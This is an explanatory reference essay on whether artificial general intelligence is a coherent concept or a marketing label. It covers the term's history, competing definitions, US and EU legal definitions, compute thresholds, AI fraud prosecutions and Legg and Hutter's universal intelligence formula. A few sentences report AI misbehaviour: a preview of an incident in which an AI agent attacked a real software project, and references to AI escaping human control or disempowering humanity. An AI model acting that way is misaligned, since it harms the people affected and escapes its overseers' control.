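# Is Artificial General Intelligence a Coherent Goal or a Marketing Term?

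## What "AI" and "AGI" mean, and what is in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad label for computer systems that do things people think require intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or steering a car. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of mental tasks people can do, though definitions differ on which tasks it must do, how well, and which people it is compared with. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

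Companies raise money to build AGI and governments plan around it, but the people who build and study these systems disagree about whether the term refers to one thing. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, described a heated debate in the field over whether the term "means anything coherent at all". Some critics go further, arguing that "AI" groups together techniques with little in common, that AGI comes from science fiction and persists because of marketing, and that the danger, as with nuclear and chemical weapons, comes from how people choose to use the technology.

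### Where the words come from

The term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in the title of a funding proposal. In early 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer seminar, according to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*. That August, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month, ten-man study in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They based it on the conjecture that one could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that use language, form concepts, solve "problems now reserved for humans" and improve themselves, and they thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these goals in a summer.

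The ambition was general from the start, but the proposed methods varied: rules for manipulating words, networks of artificial neurons, a theory of how much work a calculation takes, and randomness to supply creativity. The critics are right that "AI" has been an umbrella term since 1955, covering things that have some similarities but no single mechanism in common.

Film shaped the popular image of AI. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser) opens with HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the machine intelligence of the *Terminator* films. In 1964 the researcher I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine", now called a superintelligence, as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. He reasoned that such a machine could design still better ones, and found it curious that so few people made this point outside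 science fiction. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes the passage at length.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates from *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races that Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud defined advanced AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not need to be conscious, but they had to be able to replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

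Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper, and neither Ben Goertzel nor Shane Legg knew of it when they settled on the same term some years later. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with abilities as broad as a person's, under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he emailed friends around 2002 and that Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001.) The rival phrase "strong AI" implied that existing programs were "weak", which seemed unfair to a chess champion like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about minds. "AGI" also echoed the general factor in psychology, a single statistical dimension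 that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different tests. Goertzel said he did not love the new name, because no real intelligence is totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

The term "AGI" did not originate in science fiction or advertising, although science fiction has related ideas. Its use in marketing came later, after DeepMind's founders put it on the front page of their 2010 business plan and OpenAI's charter defined it in terms of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) traces the term's move from academia to business. The term's origin does little to settle whether it is a marketing term today.

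### Breadth and level

Discussions of AGI often conflate generality, the breadth of tasks a system can handle, with competence, how well it does them. The two can vary separately. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow set of tasks, while the first large language models, AI systems trained to predict text, could be put to many different tasks but did them poorly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with those early models, because predicting the next word of any text takes considerable knowledge about the world, and there is no fixed limit to what people can then ask the model to do. That view is defensible if the "G" means breadth alone, but most people who use the term also expect competence.

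Google DeepMind's researchers tried to separate performance from breadth in a 2023 scheme called Levels of AGI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises its levels: a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, counts as Virtuoso but narrow, while the chatbots of about 2024 were general but only "Emerging". The scheme has five performance levels above the lowest but only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five degrees of generality as well. They have a point, since a system that handles half of office work fits neither category.

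An AI system rarely performs at a single level. Current models have what researchers call a jagged profile, far above the human level in some areas and far below it in others. Burnell and colleagues therefore propose reporting a system's results on each of ten mental faculties and comparing them with the scores of a sample of adults.

People readily merge AGI with superintelligence, partly because of an argument that Gubrud made in 1997. A machine that merely equalled a human mind would not tire, could draw directly on fast processors and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling, so to reproduce human intelligence is "probably to surpass human capability". That may well be right, but it is a prediction about what would follow from reaching the human level, not a reason to use one word for both. Goertzel, who expected machines to pass the human level, calls it "an arbitrary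 point".

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, for example by using a computer, with little human direction. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. ARC-AGI, for instance, began as puzzles in which the test-taker infers a hidden rule from a few grids of coloured squares. Agents make benchmark scores harder to interpret because a modern system is a language model plus instructions, tools and sometimes other models that it can call on. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that the same model becomes "more intelligent" when an engineer builds better equipment around it.

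### Four questions

The critics' complaints answer different questions, and this reference keeps four of them apart.

1. Do the words have a usable meaning?
2. Do they name one capability?
3. Whose interests do they serve?
4. Where does the danger come from?

Answering no to the second question does not imply answering no to the first. "Medicine" covers aspirin, insulin and vaccines, which work by unrelated mechanisms, yet doctors and courts use the word without trouble. "AI" could be similarly useful even if nothing unites chess programs and chatbots.

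Whether someone profits from a term is also a separate question from whether the term has a clear meaning. Growers profit from the word "organic", but an inspector can still check a farm against the rules. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that the field's vague promises depend on "sociotechnical fictions", shared stories about a technological future, and Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports the view that AGI is "little more than a marketing term". If true, this is a reason to ask who wrote a given definition and what they stood to gain, but it doesn't show that the definition is empty. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reasonably compares a company's definition of AGI to a safety standard that the regulated firm wrote for itself, which may be sound but makes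 a poor public standard until someone independent has checked it.

A program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whatever anyone calls it. The researchers Science News interviewed add that AI has already had large effects on society, good and bad, without agreement on whether AGI is near. The remaining dispute is about what causes the danger. According to the misuse thesis, a technology is dangerous only because people choose to use it harmfully. The main rival explanation is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Gubrud considered both in a 1997 paper, mentioning the argument that machines will inevitably escape human control and then describing a technology committed to warfare and divided against itself as even more frightening.

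### Vague, ambiguous or incoherent

Critics of AGI bring three charges, often in the same breath, and each calls for a different remedy.

A vague word has clear cases and borderline ones. "Tall" is vague, and nobody proposes to give it up. Goertzel's book required AGI to have a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and the ability to solve "a variety of complex problems", and Kahn fairly asks what degree is reasonable and which problems count. This kind of vagueness does little harm unless money or law depends on exactly where the line is drawn. A coherent target here means a goal stated well enough that informed people could agree whether a given system has met it, apart from borderline cases. Borderline cases alone therefore do not disqualify AGI.

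The best-supported charge against the term "AGI" is that it is ambiguous, meaning that it has several meanings, each of which may be clear. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the confusion about whether AGI is near, or already here, to people who use different definitions "without marking the difference". These definitions differ in what they measure, not only in the threshold they set. The Levels of AGI scheme measures performance on tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) compares a system's profile of mental abilities with that of a well-educated adult. François Chollet, the researcher behind ARC-AGI, measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Aguilera Briones observes that these are three different quantities, not three estimates of the same one. A system can therefore meet one definition and fail another even when everyone agrees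 about what it did. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that when executives declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, they specified no definition or test.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a related complaint in logical terms. It argues that the claim that a system is AGI is undefined, neither true nor false, until the speaker says which tasks "general" covers. "Nearby" is similarly undefined without a reference point. Specifying the tasks resolves the problem.

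The most serious charge against AGI as a goal is that it is incoherent, since nothing could satisfy an incoherent goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making this charge. Its first premise is that humans are not general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary programs play far better, and people call him good at chess only because people in general are bad at it. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that no system with finite resources could meet a definition of AGI that requires skill at every computable task, and that a definition limited to what humans can do contradicts the word "general". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable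 given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that under real limits people can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues win that exchange, but their argument proves less than they want. The first horn of the dilemma rules out an unlimited AGI, while the second shows only that the word "general" is an exaggeration. A general hospital does not treat every possible illness, yet people understand the name. Similarly, a machine that matched the human range of mental tasks would not be contradictory just because its name overstated its abilities. Nor do the limits on unlimited skill show that such a machine is impossible, since people already perform those tasks with finite brains, though no one person performs them all. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are quibbling, and reply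 that wording matters when it sets the goal of a whole field. That is a good argument for choosing a different goal, but it does not show that the current one is incoherent.

Philosophers have two methods for dealing with such words. The first is explication, which Rudolf Carnap described as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple, but it need not match the old one in every case. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept "fish" with a more exact one that excludes whales. Sometimes one word needs two replacements. Carnap concluded this about "probability", and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) uses his example in discussing intelligence.

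The second tool is W. B. Gallie's idea that some concepts in politics, art and morality are essentially contested. Competent users disagree about them endlessly because applying the word also expresses praise. Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" has several of the features Gallie attributed to such concepts, without claiming it has them all, and predicts that better machines will not by themselves end the argument over AGI.

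### The cases

Each of the nine cases that follow applies one or more of the four questions to a specific example. The US order to call all AI "Super Intelligence" comes first because it separates a name from a legal definition, showing what "AI" means where the meaning has consequences. Legg and Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of intelligence attempts to be exact, so it fairly tests the claim that no precise version could be useful. A body of AI test scores then offers evidence on whether a single underlying capability exists. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part score, based on the psychology of human abilities, is an operational definition, which specifies what to measure and what result counts.

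The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI made large sums depend on the word AGI, so it is a natural place to look for the influence of financial interests. The 2026 declarations show people with something to sell using the word in public. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) represents researchers who would rather drop it as a goal. The last two cases concern danger. The first is nuclear and chemical weapons, a comparison the critics themselves make, so the misuse thesis should hold there if it holds anywhere. The second is an incident in which an AI agent attacked a real software project, which bears directly on whether harm always requires a person who wants it.

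## The US order to call all AI "Super Intelligence", and what "AI" means in law

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) covers letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes the order's operative sentence, under which the executive branch also "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms. But the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already counted as artificial intelligence.

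The order therefore changed very little in law. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) also found the legal definition unchanged. Trump gave the White House science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence, but only Congress can enact one. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* expects organisations to see "SI" in federal documents and "AI" in state laws and contracts in the meantime, and warns that the two terms may not always match.

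Agencies have adopted the new term unevenly. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that extended the term to emails, speeches and official titles but exempted legal language and historical records. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the department's page on its AI supply-chain programme announced an effort on "Super Intelligence" but then used "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term.

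The order borrows a broad definition of artificial intelligence from the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal AI programmes. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing a real or virtual environment, for "a given set of human-defined objectives". It has no requirement for how well the system performs or how many things it can do, so a bank's program for flagging suspicious card payments qualifies as easily as the most capable chatbot. The order applies the new name to both, although Trump's reasons for it fit only the chatbot. The order praises "today's frontier systems" for unlocking new forms of creativity, and Trump said of the technology, "It's not artificial, it's super".

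A week before Trump signed the order, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that "superintelligence" also already had a meaning. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports a different use of the word on 23 September. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar apply it to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, a definition that also covers AGI. Within a week, American politicians had used nearly the same word for any AI at all and for AI at or above the human level. A ban on superintelligence would affect a few laboratories under Sanders and Casar's definition, but under Trump's it would also outlaw the payment filter.

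Judges are unlikely to confuse these, because both documents define their terms, but a voter reading a press release sees only the word. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat whom Giella quotes, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models near or past "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu has the better argument. The renaming didn't change the legal content, because the order refers to a numbered section of the statute book, and any other label would have had the same legal effect. But "super intelligence" used to distinguish a higher level of AI from the rest, and the order applies it to both.

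### One word for every vehicle

Trump's order replaces one umbrella term with another, but critics of "AI" object to using any umbrella term. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor open *AI Snake Oil* (2024) with an imaginary world in which "vehicle" is the only word for any means of transport. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles harm the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means lorries. When engineers improve rockets, journalists report that vehicles have become faster, and customers ring their dealers to ask for the new model. Swindlers do well because buyers cannot tell which claims about vehicles are plausible.

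Critics complain that such a word lets people treat evidence about one thing as evidence about another. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about people confusing generative AI, which produces text and images, with predictive AI, which employers, courts and welfare offices use to forecast what will happen to particular people and make decisions about them. Chatbots have improved startlingly fast, which makes it easier to sell a program that supposedly forecasts whether a job applicant will do well, though the two products may have little in common beyond being called AI.

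People's lives are hard to predict for reasons that a better chatbot may not address. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams detailed records on thousands of American families, collected from a child's birth onwards. The teams used any method they liked, including the machine learning of the time, to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The best entries predicted poorly, and only slightly better than a simple statistical formula with four inputs. Newer methods might do somewhat better on the same data, but a language model's writing ability is not evidence that they would.

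Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, has a more radical criticism. In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (2023), she asks how AI came to be treated as a single thing, even by people who otherwise disagree about it. An executive who promises that AI will cure cancer and a campaigner who warns that AI will destroy jobs both make this assumption. On Suchman's account, their dispute reinforces the category, which in turn attracts investment. She accepts that the techniques sold as AI exist and have effects, but she wants people to examine particular systems, including where they operate, who controls them and what they do there.

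This is sound advice for writers. If "AI rejected the applicants" becomes "the employer ranked applicants with a model trained on its past hires", the reader learns whom to complain to. The advice is harder for legislators to follow, because firms can avoid a law that names specific techniques by switching to others. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act included a list of techniques, among them machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical methods, but the final text replaced the list with a general description.

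Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary people lack the words "bicycle" and "lorry", but English speakers who want to be specific about AI can already write "chatbot", "face recognition" or "credit score". Real traffic law uses "vehicle" alongside narrower terms without difficulty. The comparison is a good argument for using the narrow words more often, but a much weaker one for abolishing the broad word.

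### One model that does many jobs

There is also an engineering reply to the vehicle comparison. Ten years ago, a company that wanted to translate letters, summarise reports and sort complaints would usually have built or bought three systems. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) showed that one large language model, GPT-3, could attempt many language tasks when given an instruction or a few worked examples. It translated, answered questions and did simple arithmetic without retraining, though specialised systems often beat it.

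Reed and colleagues (2022) took the idea beyond language in *A Generalist Agent*. Their system, Gato, used one network with one set of learned numbers to play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. They trained it on 604 tasks, and on more than 450 of them it reached at least half of an expert's score, which is a modest standard. Someone in the vehicle world who found a machine that drove, sailed and flew would have some reason to call it simply a vehicle.

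Translation and programming now have more in common than a name, since the same trained network does both. But not everything called AI shares that network. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a separate model with its own training. Many lenders still score borrowers with regressions, and a satnav can find a route with a search method that involves no learning. Even a chatbot that appears to do a job alone may hand the calculation to another program. The breadth of a language model is also no evidence that a hiring score sold by a different company works.

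So the reply justifies a new category within AI for models that can do many jobs, rather than a belief that AI is one thing. European legislators created much the same category.

### The EU's definition, with two hard cases

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an "AI system" by what it does, without naming a technique. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the definition into seven elements. The table applies each element to a spreadsheet that predicts house prices and to an older kind of chess program, which looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions by rules its programmers wrote.

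| Element of the definition | House-price spreadsheet | Old-style chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based system | Yes | Yes |
| Designed to work with some degree of autonomy | Yes: it calculates a price without step-by-step help | Yes: it picks its own moves |
| May adapt after release | Not required | Not required |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Yes: the smallest error on past sales | Yes: to win |
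| Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Yes, on a plain reading | Doubtful: people wrote the scoring rules |
| Produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes: a price | Yes: a move |
| Outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment | Yes: the seller's asking price | Yes: the game |

Most elements of the Act's definition exclude hardly any software. Adaptation is optional because the Act uses the word "may", and almost any useful program influences some environment. Inference is the element that narrows the definition. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, separates AI from software that only carries out rules "defined solely by natural persons".

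Suppose an estate agent types fifty past sales into the spreadsheet, which fits a straight line to them, giving a price of 40,000 euros plus 3,000 euros for each square metre. For a flat of 80 square metres, the line gives 40,000 + 3,000 × 80, or 280,000 euros. The spreadsheet calculated the figure of 3,000 from the sales; nobody typed it in. This is a simple form of machine learning, so the spreadsheet seems to satisfy all seven elements.

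The Commission nevertheless places linear regression, the method in this example, outside the definition. It concedes in its guidelines that such methods can infer, but holds that they do not go beyond "basic data processing". A neural network with a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs computes the same formula, so the distinction is not mathematical. The Commission has in effect exempted methods that people have used for long enough to find ordinary. The exemption could matter because lenders use logistic regression, a close relative that gives a probability instead of a price, to help decide who gets a loan, and the Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use. Whether the exemption reaches that far is open to argument. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word.

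The guidelines exclude the old-style chess program too, because it does not learn from data. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, fits the definition. Stockfish, a free chess program, apparently met the definition in 2020, when its developers added a neural network to judge positions. This made the program stronger, but its users probably did not think it had become a different kind of thing. Chess programs were also among the early successes of AI research, so the legal term now excludes some of the field's own work. Yet the guidelines include expert systems, which can reason from knowledge that specialists have written down, so learning from data cannot be the only test.

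The American definition that Trump's order borrows has no exemption for familiar statistics. On a literal reading it covers the estate agent's spreadsheet, which the federal government would then have to call Super Intelligence. The definition also requires "human-defined" objectives, whereas the EU's includes implicit ones, which a system may pick up in training without anyone stating them. The American list of outputs omits "content", so the case for including a chatbot that writes poems would have to rest on the fact that the model works by predicting the next word. Congress has another definition in the defence authorisation act for 2019. It lists five alternatives, one of which covers any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human".

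These differences are awkward for a company that sells in both markets, but the word is still usable. Both definitions include chatbots and face-recognition systems and exclude ordinary text editors. They differ mainly on simple statistics and hand-written rules, the kind of borderline cases where a vague word is likely to cause trouble, and a legislature or court can settle those.

### Arithmetic as a stand-in for generality

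Within AI, the Act defines a narrower category called the "general-purpose AI model". Such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. Unlike most definitions of AGI, this one doesn't compare the model with people. But "significant" is vague, and a firm needs to know before it releases a model whether it has legal duties.

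Under the Commission's guidelines for such models, published in July 2025, a model should generally count if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications of two numbers) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Under the Act itself, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

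Engineers estimate training computation for a language model with a rule of thumb: six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) times the number of words or word-pieces it trains on. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion word-pieces. That gives

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³,

which is just over the lower line. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion word-pieces, which comes to roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ and clears the upper one.

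Regulators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check it against the chips used and the hours they ran. More training has also tended to produce more capable models. But as engineers find more efficient methods, models below the threshold become able to do what once required a model above it. Computation alone also doesn't measure how wide a range of tasks a model can do. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations solely to transcribe speech. It exceeds the lower threshold and produces text, but it is not general-purpose because it does one narrow job.

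The number therefore creates only a presumption. A developer may argue that its model lacks the capabilities the upper line implies, and the Commission may designate a model below that line based on factors such as benchmark results and how many businesses use it. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's upper line. Like speed limits, these figures don't mark natural boundaries, but people can still tell whether they have been exceeded.

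### Lying about AI

Prosecutors have had to give "AI" a different kind of meaning, because people lie about having it. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The app was supposed to let customers buy from any online shop with one tap. According to the indictment, Saniger raised more than $40 million and told investors that Nate's AI could complete purchases without human intervention, except in unusual cases where it failed. Prosecutors allege that the actual automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Each charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

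The case against Saniger depends little on the word "AI". If he had promised "software" and supplied a call centre, the alleged lie would have been the same. Prosecutors therefore did not need a theory of intelligence. They needed the rate of automation and evidence that investors cared about it. Investors would care because software can handle another thousand purchases for very little money, while a call centre has to pay someone to handle each one.

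In other cases the claim to have AI is more central. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Delphia had told clients that it used their data to make its artificial intelligence better at predicting which companies would succeed. The regulator found that it had no such capability. Here too, officials could compare what Delphia said its system did with what it actually did, so they did not need an exact definition of AI to find the claim false.

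If "AI" conveyed nothing, it could not have misled investors, and they would have had no ground for complaint. American courts already dismiss some sales talk as puffery, praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on, and a bare "AI-powered" on a toothbrush may well qualify. But "Our AI completes the purchase without a person" is not puffery, because it means at least that no person is at the keyboard, and that is enough to make it false.

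But fraud shows only that listeners attach a meaning to a word. Medieval merchants sold narwhal tusks as unicorn horn, and their customers understood what "unicorn horn" meant even though unicorns never existed. The Nate case likewise leaves open whether "AI" names one capability. It does suggest that a claim about AGI could be tested in the same way if the parties had defined the term in writing, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in their contract. Without such a definition, an investor who heard only that a company "had AGI" would struggle to prove a lie.

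## Legg and Hutter's mathematical definition of intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define general intelligence with an equation. They first condensed dozens of informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then gave each part of that statement a mathematical meaning. If the equation holds up, general intelligence has a precise definition, though critics can still argue that it is the wrong one.

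### Building the formula

The definition involves an agent and an environment. An agent, written π, is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a dog, or a person pressing buttons. An environment, written μ, is whatever responds to those actions, such as a maze or a chess opponent. At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent chooses its next action. The agent isn't told the rules, so it has to learn from the rewards which actions bring more of them, as a dog learns a trick from treats.

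In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. They cap the total reward in any environment at 1, so a correct guess might earn 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses "one" can expect a total of 1/2, and a player who always guesses "two" can expect 1/4. This expected total is the agent's value in that environment, V(π, μ). If the coins were biased, an agent that noticed and changed its guess would earn more than one that didn't.

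Legg and Hutter interpret the "wide range of environments" as every environment that a computer could simulate, including those with an element of chance. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligence test might ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 for the kth number also fits all four and gives 58 next. Test-setters mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler, and Legg and Hutter want agents that reason in the same way to score well on average.

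Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. For a typical string of a trillion coin tosses, the shortest program is about as long as the string itself. They give each environment μ a weight of 2 to the power of minus K(μ), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

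An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ(π), is the sum over all these environments of weight times value:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1. The formula ranks some simple agents as most people would. Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program scores higher if it keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten, because almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, scores highest. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, weights them by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

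*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, which gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe counts for about a millionth as much, so, oddly, no single environment as complex as a hospital ward noticeably affects the score. This weighting is reasonable for measuring raw ability to learn, but less so for testing whether a machine could run the ward.

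### The choice of machine

Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs are one, two and three bits long. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A does very well in the first environment and poorly in the other two, while agent B does moderately well in all three.

| | Agent A's value | Agent B's value | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
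| Environment 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Environment 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

On machine 1, A scores 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.4875 and B scores 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.475, so A is slightly more intelligent. On machine 2, the first two environments swap weights, so A scores 0.2875 and B scores 0.5, although neither agent has changed.

The weights can change in this way because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. To calculate K, one must first choose a reference machine, an idealised computer with its own programming language. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, would favour environments easy to describe with lists. One resembling Prolog, a language for logic, would favour environments governed by logical rules.

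Mathematicians usually regard this as a minor problem, because a program for one machine will run on another if a translator program comes first. Switching machines therefore changes any complexity by at most the length of the translator. But universal intelligence uses the complexity as an exponent. In the example above, a difference of one bit was enough to reverse the ranking. A translator of only 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be small as long as the machine was simple.

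Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect could be. In one example, the agent's first action earns it either the maximum reward or nothing for ever. They construct weights that put 99.9 per cent of the total on this environment, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on which first action it happens to take.

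Their general results use a similar trick. For any agent that a computer could run, they add an environment that behaves normally while the player copies that agent but gives no reward after the first deviation. If this environment has enough weight, copying the agent is the best policy. So for any such agent, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as anyone likes. There is also a machine on which the original AIXI scores close to zero while some other agent scores close to 1. Hutter co-wrote the definition, yet he and Leike call the measure "entirely subjective" and AIXI a "relative theory" of intelligence.

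These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves say that people should regard them as unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. Markus Müller tried to find one by considering how easily universal machines can simulate each other, but he proved that the average he was looking for doesn't exist. One could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but choosing the standard raises the same problem.

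The formula is exact only after someone has chosen the reference machine, which means choosing which problems matter most. Legg and Hutter specified the tasks, as *The Relativity of AGI* demands, by including every computable one, but they still had to decide how much each one counts.

### From a definition to a test

Nobody can calculate the score, even after choosing a machine. The calculation requires finding the shortest program that produces a given output, which means ruling out every shorter one. Some of those programs run for a very long time and others never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can always determine whether a program will stop.

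Legg and Hutter accept this and argue that a definition does not also have to be a test. They compare intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that would allow a significantly shorter description, and nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. If they defined "random" as passing a fixed list of tests instead, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good comparison, and it anticipates a familiar complaint about AI benchmarks. But it also means that universal intelligence is not an operational definition. The definition also sets no threshold, so even if Υ could be measured perfectly, people would still have to argue over what score counts as AGI.

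Legg and Veness built one approximation, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They generate random programs in a language with eight symbols, treat each program as an environment, let the agent interact with it, and average the rewards. They don't need to calculate weights, because each additional bit in a program halves its chance of being drawn. They discard programs that run too long and run each of the rest twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

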